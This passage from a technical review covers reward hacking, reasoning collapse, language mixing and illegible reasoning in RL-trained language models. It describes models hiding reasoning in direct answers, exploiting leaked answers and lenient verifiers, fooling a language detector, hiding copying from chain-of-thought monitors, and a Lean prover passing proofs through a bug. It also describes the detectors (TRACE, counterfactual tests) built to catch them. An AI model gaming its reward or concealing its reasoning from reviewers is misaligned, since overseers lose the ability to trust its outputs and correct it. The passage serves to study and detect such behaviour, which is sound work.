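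A model that hides long reasoning in a direct answer is exploiting the reward even when the answer is correct, because the bonus was for answering without long reasoning. Gan and colleagues mostly stopped this by giving the lowest reward to any direct answer more than twice the average length of the final write-up that follows the model's reasoning on the same problem. Token use fell by about half compared with the starting models, and fewer than 10% of direct answers on each test set still contained hidden reasoning.

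### Reasoning that fades without a length reward

Training can make a model's written reasoning matter less to its answers even when the reward doesn't favor brevity. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. An average difference near zero means the reasoning hardly affects the answer. The average fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On a task that involved rotating and cropping matrices, for example, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

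They then trained separate models to answer the same puzzles directly. On tasks where the written reasoning had ended up unused and was too vague for an outside reader to work out the answer from it, the models trained to reason scored 5.3 points lower on average than the direct ones. On the other tasks, they scored 18 points higher. If a model gives up reasoning that contributes nothing, the change is benign drift, unless the designer needs the reasoning for monitoring.

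A model may also skip reasoning because it never learned to reason usefully about the task. For eight of the tasks with unused reasoning, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without these examples, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With more examples, up to 512, it reached roughly 50% to 63%, and the answers depended much more on the reasoning. The examples may simply have taught the model how to do the puzzles, but the result still shows that steady held-out accuracy doesn't prove skipping the reasoning was the best strategy available.

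In other runs, the loss of reasoning coincided with a loss of accuracy. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained models to decide whether queries and texts on Netflix met its guidelines, with human yes-or-no judgements as the correct answers. After about 70 steps of GRPO, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's responses suddenly got shorter. On the task of spotting sensitive queries, they fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and the model's F1 score, averaged over the two labels, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. The untrained model had scored 0.748 without reasoning, so training seems to have removed only the benefit of reasoning.

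Dong and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. Their explanation is that guessing the label gets as much reward as deliberating and takes far fewer tokens, but the reward did not penalize token use. GRPO's bias towards short correct answers can't account for most of the loss, because Dr. GRPO, which removes that bias, still finished at 0.758. The two-way choice may matter more, because a guess often matches the label, so careful reasoning has less of an advantage. The collapse wasn't inevitable, since a Mistral model improved from 0.724 to 0.765 under the same training.

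The first two attempts to restore the reasoning caused new faults. Rewarding every extra token led the model to write nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit, and its score fell to 0.210. Penalising responses below a target length led it to write about 990 tokens of coherent filler and then guess, scoring 0.760. The version that worked rewarded length only if the label was correct and the response was still below the target. Responses then averaged about 980 tokens, and the score rose to 0.851.

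### Forcing an early answer

TRACE, the detector from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, looks for policies that need little of the reasoning they write. The name is short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC stands for the area under a curve. The method works as follows:

1. Take a response and cut its reasoning at several fractions of its full length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
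3. Score the forced answers with the training verifier. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and averaged the rewards. For code, they sampled one program and used the fraction of tests it passed.
4. Plot the average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.
5. Compare this area with the average for the model before training. A larger area counts as a sign of hacking.

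Here are two invented curves for the circle problem, from a policy that copies "ref: 19" and a policy that works the answer out:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when copying | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward when solving | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The trapezoid rule adds the six values, counting the two end values at half weight, and multiplies the sum by the spacing of 0.2. For the copying policy, this gives 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.92. For the solving policy, it gives 0.2 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.30. If the starting model averaged 0.35, TRACE would flag only the copying policy.

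The researchers tested the method by planting loopholes. In one maths setting, each prompt began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. For code, they either put a correct solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or changed the verifier to accept any program containing the keyword "else". They trained control models on the same tasks without loopholes, and counted a model as hacking once its reward exceeded the control's.

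They used counterfactual tests to label individual responses. When the prompt leaked the answer, they replaced the leaked answer with a false one, and counted a response as a hack if the model succeeded with the true leak and failed with the false one. When the loophole was in the verifier, they rescored the same response with the loophole closed.

The written reasoning often looked plausible. One problem asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and its disguised answer was 0. The model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, commented on whether the path was possible, and concluded that the maximum was 0. Under the verifier that accepted negative numbers, a model derived 22 and then answered −22.

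For comparison, the researchers had larger language models read the reasoning for signs of hacking. On one model's responses to prompts with and without the leak, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in maths, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor less than 0.1. When only about a quarter of the maths problems contained a leak, TRACE still scored above 0.8. The monitors had particular trouble detecting the added minus sign because the reasoning before it was intact. The forced early answers, however, were already negative.

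A monitor detects reward hacking better when the shortcut requires reasoning. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, models took longer to exploit the leak but eventually earned almost the same reward. To use the leak, the models had to write out the calculation, which the monitor could detect.

Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly in the hacking run and its control, so neither showed which model was hacking. The TRACE score rose sharply in the hacking run and stayed flat in the control.

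A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning before its programs, which left the method nothing to measure, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the comparison. An engineer who sees this can run the programs against a stricter test suite, which doesn't need the reasoning.

Changes in length also affect the score, because TRACE measures the fraction of reasoning kept, not the number of tokens. Suppose a policy always answers correctly once it has 300 tokens of reasoning. If the whole reasoning takes 1,000 tokens, the policy earns reward from the 30% point and the area is 0.70. If it drops unnecessary checks and stops after 400 tokens, it earns reward from the 75% point and the area is 0.25, although it solves the problem in the same way. A policy that can copy the answer immediately has an area near 1 at any length. When response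 length has changed during a run, plotting reward against token count as well is therefore safer.

Later work mostly confirms that TRACE beats reading the reasoning, but less impressively in code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, repeated the comparison on three models with three to four billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the monitor. Their faulty verifiers accepted any multiple of 5 in maths and any answer containing a 2 in code. The ranges of F1 scores across the three models were:

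| Detector | Maths, leaked answer | Maths, faulty verifier | Code, leaked answer | Code, faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o monitor | 0.59–0.62 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.38–0.52 |
| TRACE | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Their detector | 0.89–0.90 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.73–0.80 |

Their detector also forces early answers, but measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible first tokens of the answer. It needs no verifier and takes less than a tenth of the time. For both truncation methods, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on labelled examples, which someone looking for an unknown loophole would not have.

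TRACE is weakest early in training, when a warning would be most useful. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their gradient method and found that, on the maths task with leaked answers, its F1 score was at most 53% at checkpoints before hacking became dominant at around step 20.

### When a capable model answers early

The main objection to TRACE is that the area under the curve measures how soon the model can earn the reward, but not how the model earns it. A model that has become better at mathematics can also give the right answer early, and TRACE would then flag its improvement as hacking.

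This happens in models with no leak to exploit. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answer multiple-choice questions before they had finished reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the models were highly accurate from the start of their reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. Across the DeepSeek-R1 family, the classifiers could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models. Stopping the reasoning once a classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

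The TRACE experiments partly address this concern. The control models became better at maths without their scores rising, and in a run with GRPO the control's score fell. But these were small models working on problems chosen to be hard for them, so the result may not hold for a strong model on easy problems. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* acknowledges that the method suits only tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, and that a habit of overlong reasoning could inflate the score. It suggests measuring that inflation by comparing the trained and starting models on questions known to have no loophole.

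A more direct answer is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the policy's answer follows it. In the circle problem, an engineer can delete "ref: 19" or replace it with "ref: 23":

| Policy | With "ref: 19" | With no reference | With "ref: 23" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and ignores the reference | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Could solve the problem but copies the reference | 19 | 19 | 23 |
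| Cannot solve the problem and copies the reference | 19 | Usually wrong | 23 |

Falsifying the reference shows whether the policy uses it, whereas deleting it only shows whether the policy can solve the problem without it. A policy that can solve the problem but copies anyway still answers correctly when the reference is deleted, but gives the wrong answer when it is falsified. TRACE falsified the leak for this reason, while Zhang and colleagues labelled responses by removing it. Repeating the truncation with "ref: 23" also answers the objection that a capable model may reach the answer early without copying. Such a model still reaches 19 early, whereas a copying policy answers 23 and gets no reward.

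One extra attempt isn't enough for this test. If a policy ignores the reference and solves the problem half the time, the extra attempt will fail for half of its correct answers, and the test will wrongly count those as hacks. Sampling perhaps 16 answers under each condition and counting how many equal 23 works better, because a policy will rarely produce that number without copying it. The starting model needs the same test, since it may already copy numbers from the prompt. If it answers 23 twice in 16 attempts and the trained policy does so 14 times, training has made copying more common.

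All of this requires knowing what to change. TRACE can help with the search, because hacked and honest responses tend to form separate groups by score. When the researchers gave a language model samples from the two groups, it identified the disguised problem numbers as the leak. It did not find the leak when the groups were based on the monitor's labels. However, the instructions already mentioned that hacked cases typically have hints at the start of the question, which weakens the evidence that the model discovered the leak itself.

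Changing the numbers in a problem exposes remembered answers, but some shortcuts don't depend on any information in the prompt that a tester could falsify. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the policy may guess, perhaps by favouring the option that is most often correct in the training data. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning on their logic questions supported the chosen answer. Shuffling the options is a simpler way to detect a preference for one letter, because a policy that favours C will keep choosing it after the correct answer has moved.

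## Language switching and unreadable reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 400 of 500 words are English, the reward is 0.8. *DeepSeek-R1* describes adding this number directly to the rest of the reward.

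The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy. DeepSeek measured the drop on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's responses, not on R1 itself. With the reward, that model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. Several later papers cite this result as a hint that switching languages helps a model reason.

### Why switching alone is not an exploit

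Suppose a policy solves the circle problem by completing the square in Chinese and then answers 19. The verifier checks only the final integer, so its result doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, and switching to Chinese doesn't exploit it. If the policy instead copied the answer from "ref: 19" and wrote Chinese around it, the copying would be the exploit.

This argument applies only to text that the verifier ignores. The language of the final answer can affect the verdict, as it did in *TinyV*, where the mathematics verifier rejected many correct answers. A judge model that reads the reasoning might also grade one language less strictly than another, and the policy could then gain reward by switching languages.

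An answer-only reward also doesn't penalize the policy for reasoning in a language other than the user's. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly answered in the prompt's language but often reasoned in others, especially when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models tend to reason in English even when the prompt is in another language and explicitly asks for that language.

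Whether a language switch is harmless therefore depends on how it affects correctness and whether the designer needs the reasoning in a particular language.

### Counting switches

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied switches between Chinese and English. Their program first removes mathematical notation, which belongs to neither language. It also ignores function names such as "sin", single letters, and short strings of capitals that usually name points in a figure. It then counts each switch from Chinese characters to English words or the reverse.

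They ran the count on MATH-500 problems in both languages. With English prompts, most models never switched. These are some of the results with Chinese prompts:

| Model | Last main kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
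| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The models trained with RLVR switched languages on more problems than the fine-tuned models did. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues say their claim that RLVR promotes language mixing is preliminary.

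R1 switched languages far more often than R1-Zero, although only R1 had a reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is their sampling method, which always took the most likely next token. But R1's switches were short, and the share of its tokens outside the prompt's language was less than half of R1-Zero's (last column). The reward measured the share of words in the target language, not the number of switches, so the reward may have worked as designed. An engineer who tracks only the number of switches or only the share of tokens could misjudge whether mixing has increased.

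To follow mixing during training, Li and colleagues took checkpoints from a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on English MATH-500 problems:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
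| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored well above single-language ones, so by the covariance test the reward favoured mixing or something correlated with it. Li and colleagues say that mixed responses consistently outperformed the others, but in their own figures mixed responses scored lower at step 1,200, and mixing still rose to 100% afterwards.

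The percentages are also less reliable than they appear. Each is a multiple of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have contributed as few as 64 responses. In that case, only nine responses at step 1,200 kept to one language. Li and colleagues say they compared rollouts within groups, but the differences they report match deviations from the average of all responses at a checkpoint, so they may have pooled problems of different difficulty.

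### What the switches look like

Most switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese responses were single words or short phrases. For example, the model wrote "undefined" in English for division by zero. The word takes one token in English and two in Chinese, and the usual Chinese terms are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer".

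A fourth kind of switch occurred when the model was stuck. It would flag a possible error and continue in English, often without solving the problem. These switches would make language mixing look harmful in any simple comparison of right and wrong answers, even if it did no harm.

Wang, Lange and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activity into the words it would predict if processing stopped there. For Hindi prompts, the middle layers of a 70-billion-parameter model mostly yielded words in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written reasoning. On this account, language mixing reflects a preference the model already had. They did not trace where in training that preference came from.

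### Forcing one language

Li and colleagues then made QwQ-32B-Preview reason only in Chinese by blocking all English words during decoding. Accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, from 90.6% to about 85%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.0017).

The same restriction had the opposite effect on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from China's college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that the model handles these problems better in Chinese, probably because it has seen many of them in that language, but switches to English out of habit. Without restrictions, it solved 87.7% of the problems when prompted in Chinese and 84.3% when prompted in English.

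If switching sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, a model might do better by choosing when to switch languages. To test this, Li and colleagues blocked a single switch, or forced one where the model was undecided between languages, and let the model finish the response. A switch counted as helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. Of 2,670 positions in the Gaokao responses, 76% made no difference, 14% were helpful and 10% harmful.

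They then trained a small network, or probe, to predict these labels from the model's internal activity. During generation, they used its predictions to block switches predicted to be harmful and force those predicted to be helpful. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 on MATH-500, averaged over five random splits of the problems. Two thirds of the interventions on Gaokao problems favoured English, so the probe had not simply learned to keep the model in Chinese.

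The 2.92-point gain on Gaokao Cloze is weak evidence because each test split held about 24 problems, so the gain is less than one extra correct answer per split. The helpful and harmful labels are also less reliable because changing any word can alter the rest of a long solution and sometimes, by chance, its final answer. Forcing a synonym in the same language at the same positions would show how many helpful and harmful cases come from changing a word, regardless of language.

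The loss on MATH-500 is better established, but it has more than one possible cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself lower performance. The loss may also come from removing English rather than from preventing the model from mixing languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues offer some evidence on both points. They restricted the script in which three models distilled from R1 could reason about puzzles with lying and truth-telling islanders. For Chinese, English and French prompts, restricting reasoning to the prompt's own script left accuracy about the same, so blocking words does not always lower performance. For Hindi prompts, forcing Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to its original value. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them.

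These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from reasoning in a language the model handles well, and less from mixing languages. But they cover only one kind of puzzle, and the script restriction can't distinguish English from French. A run on MATH-500 with Chinese prompts and English-only reasoning would test Li and colleagues' result more directly.

### Why Logic-RL points the other way

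Xie and colleagues compared the answer rewards of responses with and without certain foreign words on their own islander puzzles. Responses with the foreign words generally scored lower, and the team concluded that mixing languages significantly reduces reasoning ability.

That comparison is correlational, because the model's own behavior determined which responses were mixed, and those responses may have differed in other ways, most obviously in puzzle difficulty. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that mixing generally increased with the number of characters in the same kind of puzzle, and puzzles with more characters also produce more wrong answers. The switches that QwQ-32B-Preview made when stuck could produce the same link between mixing and wrong answers within a single puzzle.

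An intervention avoids this problem by holding the puzzle fixed and changing the language. However, it only shows what happens when an already trained model is prevented from switching. A model trained in only one language might have learned to reason well without switching. Li and colleagues' restriction is therefore better evidence than Xie and colleagues' comparison about whether switching helps a trained model, but it doesn't measure how much performance a model would lose if a language reward were applied during training.

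Chinese words became steadily more common in English responses over the first 1,800 steps of Xie and colleagues' run, even though responses with foreign words received lower rewards. If this gap had held among responses to the same problem, training should have made the words rarer. Either the gap came from pooling easy and hard problems, or the words spread for some other reason.

### When correctness selects a language

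Reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in even when the reward doesn't depend on language. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this had to happen if training worked as they expected. They used easy multiple-choice science questions, each tagged A or B at the top. They first fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer questions tagged A and refuse those tagged B when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese.

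They then ran 200 steps of GRPO on questions tagged B, rewarding only the correct final answer. The averages over three runs were:

| Questions | Reasoning in Chinese | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tag B, used in training | 42% → 97% | 38% → 87% |
| Tag A, not used in training | 40% → 95% | 55% → 11% |

At the start, the model reasoned in Chinese on 42% of the B questions and got 88% of those right. Those correct answers make up 37% of all B questions, close to the measured overall accuracy of 38%. Nearly all the possible improvement was in the choice of language, so training on correctness changed the language.

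On the A questions, the same change was harmful drift. When the model reasoned in Chinese, it also refused to answer, though it still had the ability, since these were the same kind of question as the training questions. An engineer who looked only at the training questions would have seen higher accuracy and an odd but apparently useful change of language.

The researchers had tied language to correctness on purpose, so the experiment shows that such selection can happen but not how often it does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a less artificial case in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in five languages and then trained it on correctness alone, and the model went back to English. For French prompts, the share of reasoning steps in French fell from 79.2% to 3.1%, while accuracy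 rose from 25.3% to 33.7%. For Thai, the share fell from 89.6% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 22.2% to 31.5%. Some of the accuracy gain would probably have come from reinforcement learning in any language, so these figures don't show how much the return to English contributed.

### What a language reward costs

After early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, Mistral trained its reasoning model *Magistral* to think in the user's language. The company translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. During training, it removed mathematics and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then used a classifier to identify the language of each. If all three matched, the response received an extra 0.1 in reward. Mistral reports that this nearly stopped the switching without lowering performance on reasoning tasks.

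*Think Natively* (2025) presents M-Thinker, a method that combines a language reward with a judge model's score for how well the reasoning matches the model's own reasoning in English. Removing the language reward raised accuracy, but every response was then in English.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. These are their results on a multilingual set of competition problems, in percent:

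| Training | Accuracy, French | Steps in French | Accuracy, Thai | Steps in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.6 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 7.1 |
| Extra 0.1 for a response in the right language | 35.0 | 96.5 | 29.8 | 99.8 |
| M-Thinker | 41.6 | 93.9 | 36.8 | 92.1 |
| Their method | 42.6 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 95.6 |

The simple bonus lowered scores by 6.6 points in French and 10.1 in Thai. The paper's method avoided most of that loss by changing the language gradually. It started by fine-tuning on English reasoning with 30% of the steps machine-translated into the target language. During reinforcement learning, a correct response received the bonus if at least 10% of its steps were in that language, and the threshold rose towards 95% as the policy met it. A version that gave a larger bonus for each additional step in the target language changed the language faster but was less accurate throughout.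 Because the method also used different fine-tuning data, the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradual threshold alone.

In GRPO, a bonus of 0.1 alone decides which answers training favours when every answer to a problem is correct, even if correctness earns a reward of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, as it does with small length penalties.

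### Text that satisfies the detector

When the reward depends on the language of a response, the language detector becomes part of the verifier, and a policy can exploit its weaknesses. This happened when Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model with M-Thinker. One Thai prompt asked for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a finite decimal expansion. The model reached the correct answer, 1/201, but its response mixed Thai, Chinese and English, often within one line. The detector still classified the response as Thai with a probability of more than 0.9999.

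The detector classified each response as a whole. A moderate amount of Thai outweighed everything else, probably because Thai script is nearly unique to one language. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the policy used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to raise the judge's score and added enough Thai to pass the detector. The language bonus was "largely effective" in their runs when used alone, so the problem seems to have come from combining it with the judge's score.

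This is exploitation even though the answer is correct. The designer wanted reasoning that a Thai reader could follow, and the response earned the language reward without providing it. The mathematics can still count as a legitimate strategy, since it earned the other part of the reward by being correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested M-Thinker as a rival method in their own setup, so the original version may behave better, but the printed example leaves little doubt that their copy learned to exploit the language reward.

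When a response had to be correct and have at least 80% of its steps in the target language, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and the paper's own method scored 37.9%. At a 95% threshold, M-Thinker fell to 22.9%, while the paper's method fell only to 34.3%. An audit that used only the 80% threshold would have rated the two methods as nearly equal.

Counting steps can also be exploited. Wang, Liu and colleagues treated each line as a step, so a policy could put most of its English into one very long line and keep the other lines in the target language. They checked the longest line of each response, which in French averaged 223 tokens with their method and 178 after training on correctness alone. The exploit would produce the same kind of increase, but DeepSeek-V3 found mixed languages in at most 1.6% of the longest lines. They also ran the detector used in training a second time, but the DeepSeek-V3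 check is more convincing because that model had played no part in the reward.

A model could increase DeepSeek's word-share reward by padding. If a chain of thought has 150 English and 50 Chinese words, adding 300 words of English filler raises the English share from 75% to 90% without translating anything. Tracking the number of foreign words as well as their share would reveal the padding.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

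Mixed languages and unreadable reasoning are different problems. A bilingual reviewer or a translation program can deal with most of the switches that Li and colleagues describe. Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, fewer than 5% of tokens were outside the prompt's language. Translation can't help when the text has no recoverable meaning or is written in a shorthand that only the model can use.

For the circle problem, "centre (11, 8), r² = 72, leftmost 11 − 6√2, so 19" is very short, but anyone who knows the method can check it. No one can check "Eleven lean, seventy hold, 19", even if the words helped the model reach the answer. The verifier accepts both. If the policy moves from the first style to the second and stays equally accurate, the designer loses only the ability to review the reasoning. That loss is harmful drift if the verifier-intent statement requires the reasoning to be reviewable.

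*CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, measures illegibility with three judge models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each estimates what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant to the task, and the final figure is the average. The judges' instructions list corrupted text, garbled passages in several languages and steps that are impossible to interpret, and specify that a response with a correct answer can still contain illegible reasoning.

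This measure is useful for comparing checkpoints, but it combines two problems that need different fixes. A clear paragraph about the wrong subject and a string of broken characters both raise the percentage. Judge models may also correctly interpret text that a human reviewer can't, particularly when it mixes languages the reviewer doesn't know.

Other measurements test whether a reader can use the reasoning. In the puzzle experiments of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, some of the reasoning stayed in ordinary English but became too vague for an outside reader to derive the answer. A score for broken text would have missed this. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* raises the possibility that familiar words gradually acquire other meanings, which such a score would also miss.

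A designer who needs reviewers to catch mistakes can test that directly:

1. Take 100 correct solutions from the early checkpoint and 100 from the late one, on the same problems.
2. In half of each set, change one number or step so that the argument no longer works, and leave the final answer alone.
3. Mix the solutions and have reviewers mark the ones that contain an error.
4. Compare how many planted errors they find at each checkpoint, and how many sound solutions they wrongly reject.

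In the circle problem, the planted error could give the squared radius as 82 instead of 72. If reviewers find 40 of 50 errors in the early solutions and 25 of 50 in the late ones, with a similar number of false alarms in each, the reasoning has become harder to check. Repeating the test after translating the foreign-language passages shows how much of the decline comes from language alone.

### Whether to train on the reasoning text

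Xie and colleagues recommend penalising mixed languages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on reasoning models, describes a severe penalty. During the RLHF stage, a response that switches languages in its reasoning or final summary gets a score 10 below the lowest in the batch. A better answer cannot make up for that, whereas under Magistral's bonus a correct response in mixed languages can still earn more than a wrong one in a single language.

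Li and colleagues advise caution about rigid language constraints because switching can improve accuracy, and Wang, Lange and colleagues question whether developers should eliminate mixing at all. Both groups are concerned that models could lose ability. For a related reason, the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1* considers only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, although the harmlessness reward covers the reasoning as well.

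Some AI safety researchers object to rewarding or penalising the reasoning text for another reason. Reviewers read this text to find out how a model reached its answer. If training also rewards text that looks acceptable, the policy may learn to produce it without changing how it reaches its answers. In the Thai example, a small case of this, pressure on the language produced text that passed the detector but was harder to read.

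The objection applies most strongly to penalties on what the reasoning reveals. Suppose a policy writes "the prompt gives ref: 19, so I will use that", and the designer penalises such remarks. The policy can avoid the penalty by no longer copying or by copying without mentioning it, and an answer-only verifier rewards both equally. Requiring English is less risky, because a policy can report copying in English as easily as in any other language. A general reward for clarity carries an intermediate risk, since a judge may prefer a tidy false derivation to a confused but honest one.

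A designer can often make reasoning more readable without a language reward. Reviewers can read a translation of mixed-language reasoning, which doesn't change the policy. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, which gave it a readable style. If these steps are not enough and the reasoning has to stay in one language, a small language reward is defensible, provided that human readers and a detector not used in the reward check the result.

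## Unconventional solutions

A policy can also change how it solves problems. An unfamiliar method is harder to judge than a longer answer because a reviewer may not know whether it works at all. Formal theorem proving relies less on the reviewer's judgment because a program checks every step of a proof, however strange, but a false discovery still passed such a check in 2025.

In April 2025, the company DeepSeek released two models that write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The models have 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, and each can reason in prose before writing a proof or write the proof directly. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks finished proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the models with GRPO, sampling 32 proofs per theorem and rewarding each with 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if it didn't.

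### Thirteen problems that only the small model solved

PutnamBench is a set of Lean translations of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems. The smaller one, writing proofs directly, solved 13 that the larger one had missed. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues credited this to an unusual technique that they did not find in the larger model's proofs. The smaller model often converted whole numbers into cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and back again.

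These are the best results for each model and mode on the paper's five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning first | 671B, direct | 671B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet, test half | 24.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ProverBench | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| CombiBench | 8 problems | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| PutnamBench | 23 problems | 11 | 16 | 49 |

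On the first four benchmarks, the small model's direct proofs scored lowest. On PutnamBench, they did twice as well as its reasoned proofs and beat the larger model's direct proofs. A real skill with cardinals could explain this, but the result appears in only one model, one mode and one benchmark, which is a good reason to read the proofs.

Ren and colleagues printed two of them. The first concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal, which means that the products of matching entries in any two rows add up to zero. If some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, the task is to prove that ab ≤ n. The model's argument has three steps:

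$$ab = \text{toNat}(ab) \le \text{toNat}(n) = n$$

`toNat` turns a cardinal into a whole number. The two equalities only convert between kinds of number, and the inequality between them restates the original problem in different notation. Instead of proving that inequality, the model wrote `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help.

The argument never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the claim is false without that condition. In a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s, a and b are both 2, so ab is 4 while n is 2. A reader can reject the proof from this counterexample without knowing any Lean.

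Jiang (2025) opened a discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's public chat the day the models were released. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out that apart from `apply?`, the two printed proofs established nothing of substance. Within hours, others confirmed that both were incomplete. They also found a third case among the proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems.

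DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. According to a participant in Jiang's thread who read the new version, it acknowledges on page 10 that the 7B model used a bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and that this behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs. The April version used the same phrase for a skill that the larger model lacked. The acknowledgement does not establish how many of the 13 problems the small model solved without the bug. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, suggests that the small model's advantage came from learning the exploit.

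### Why Lean printed no warning

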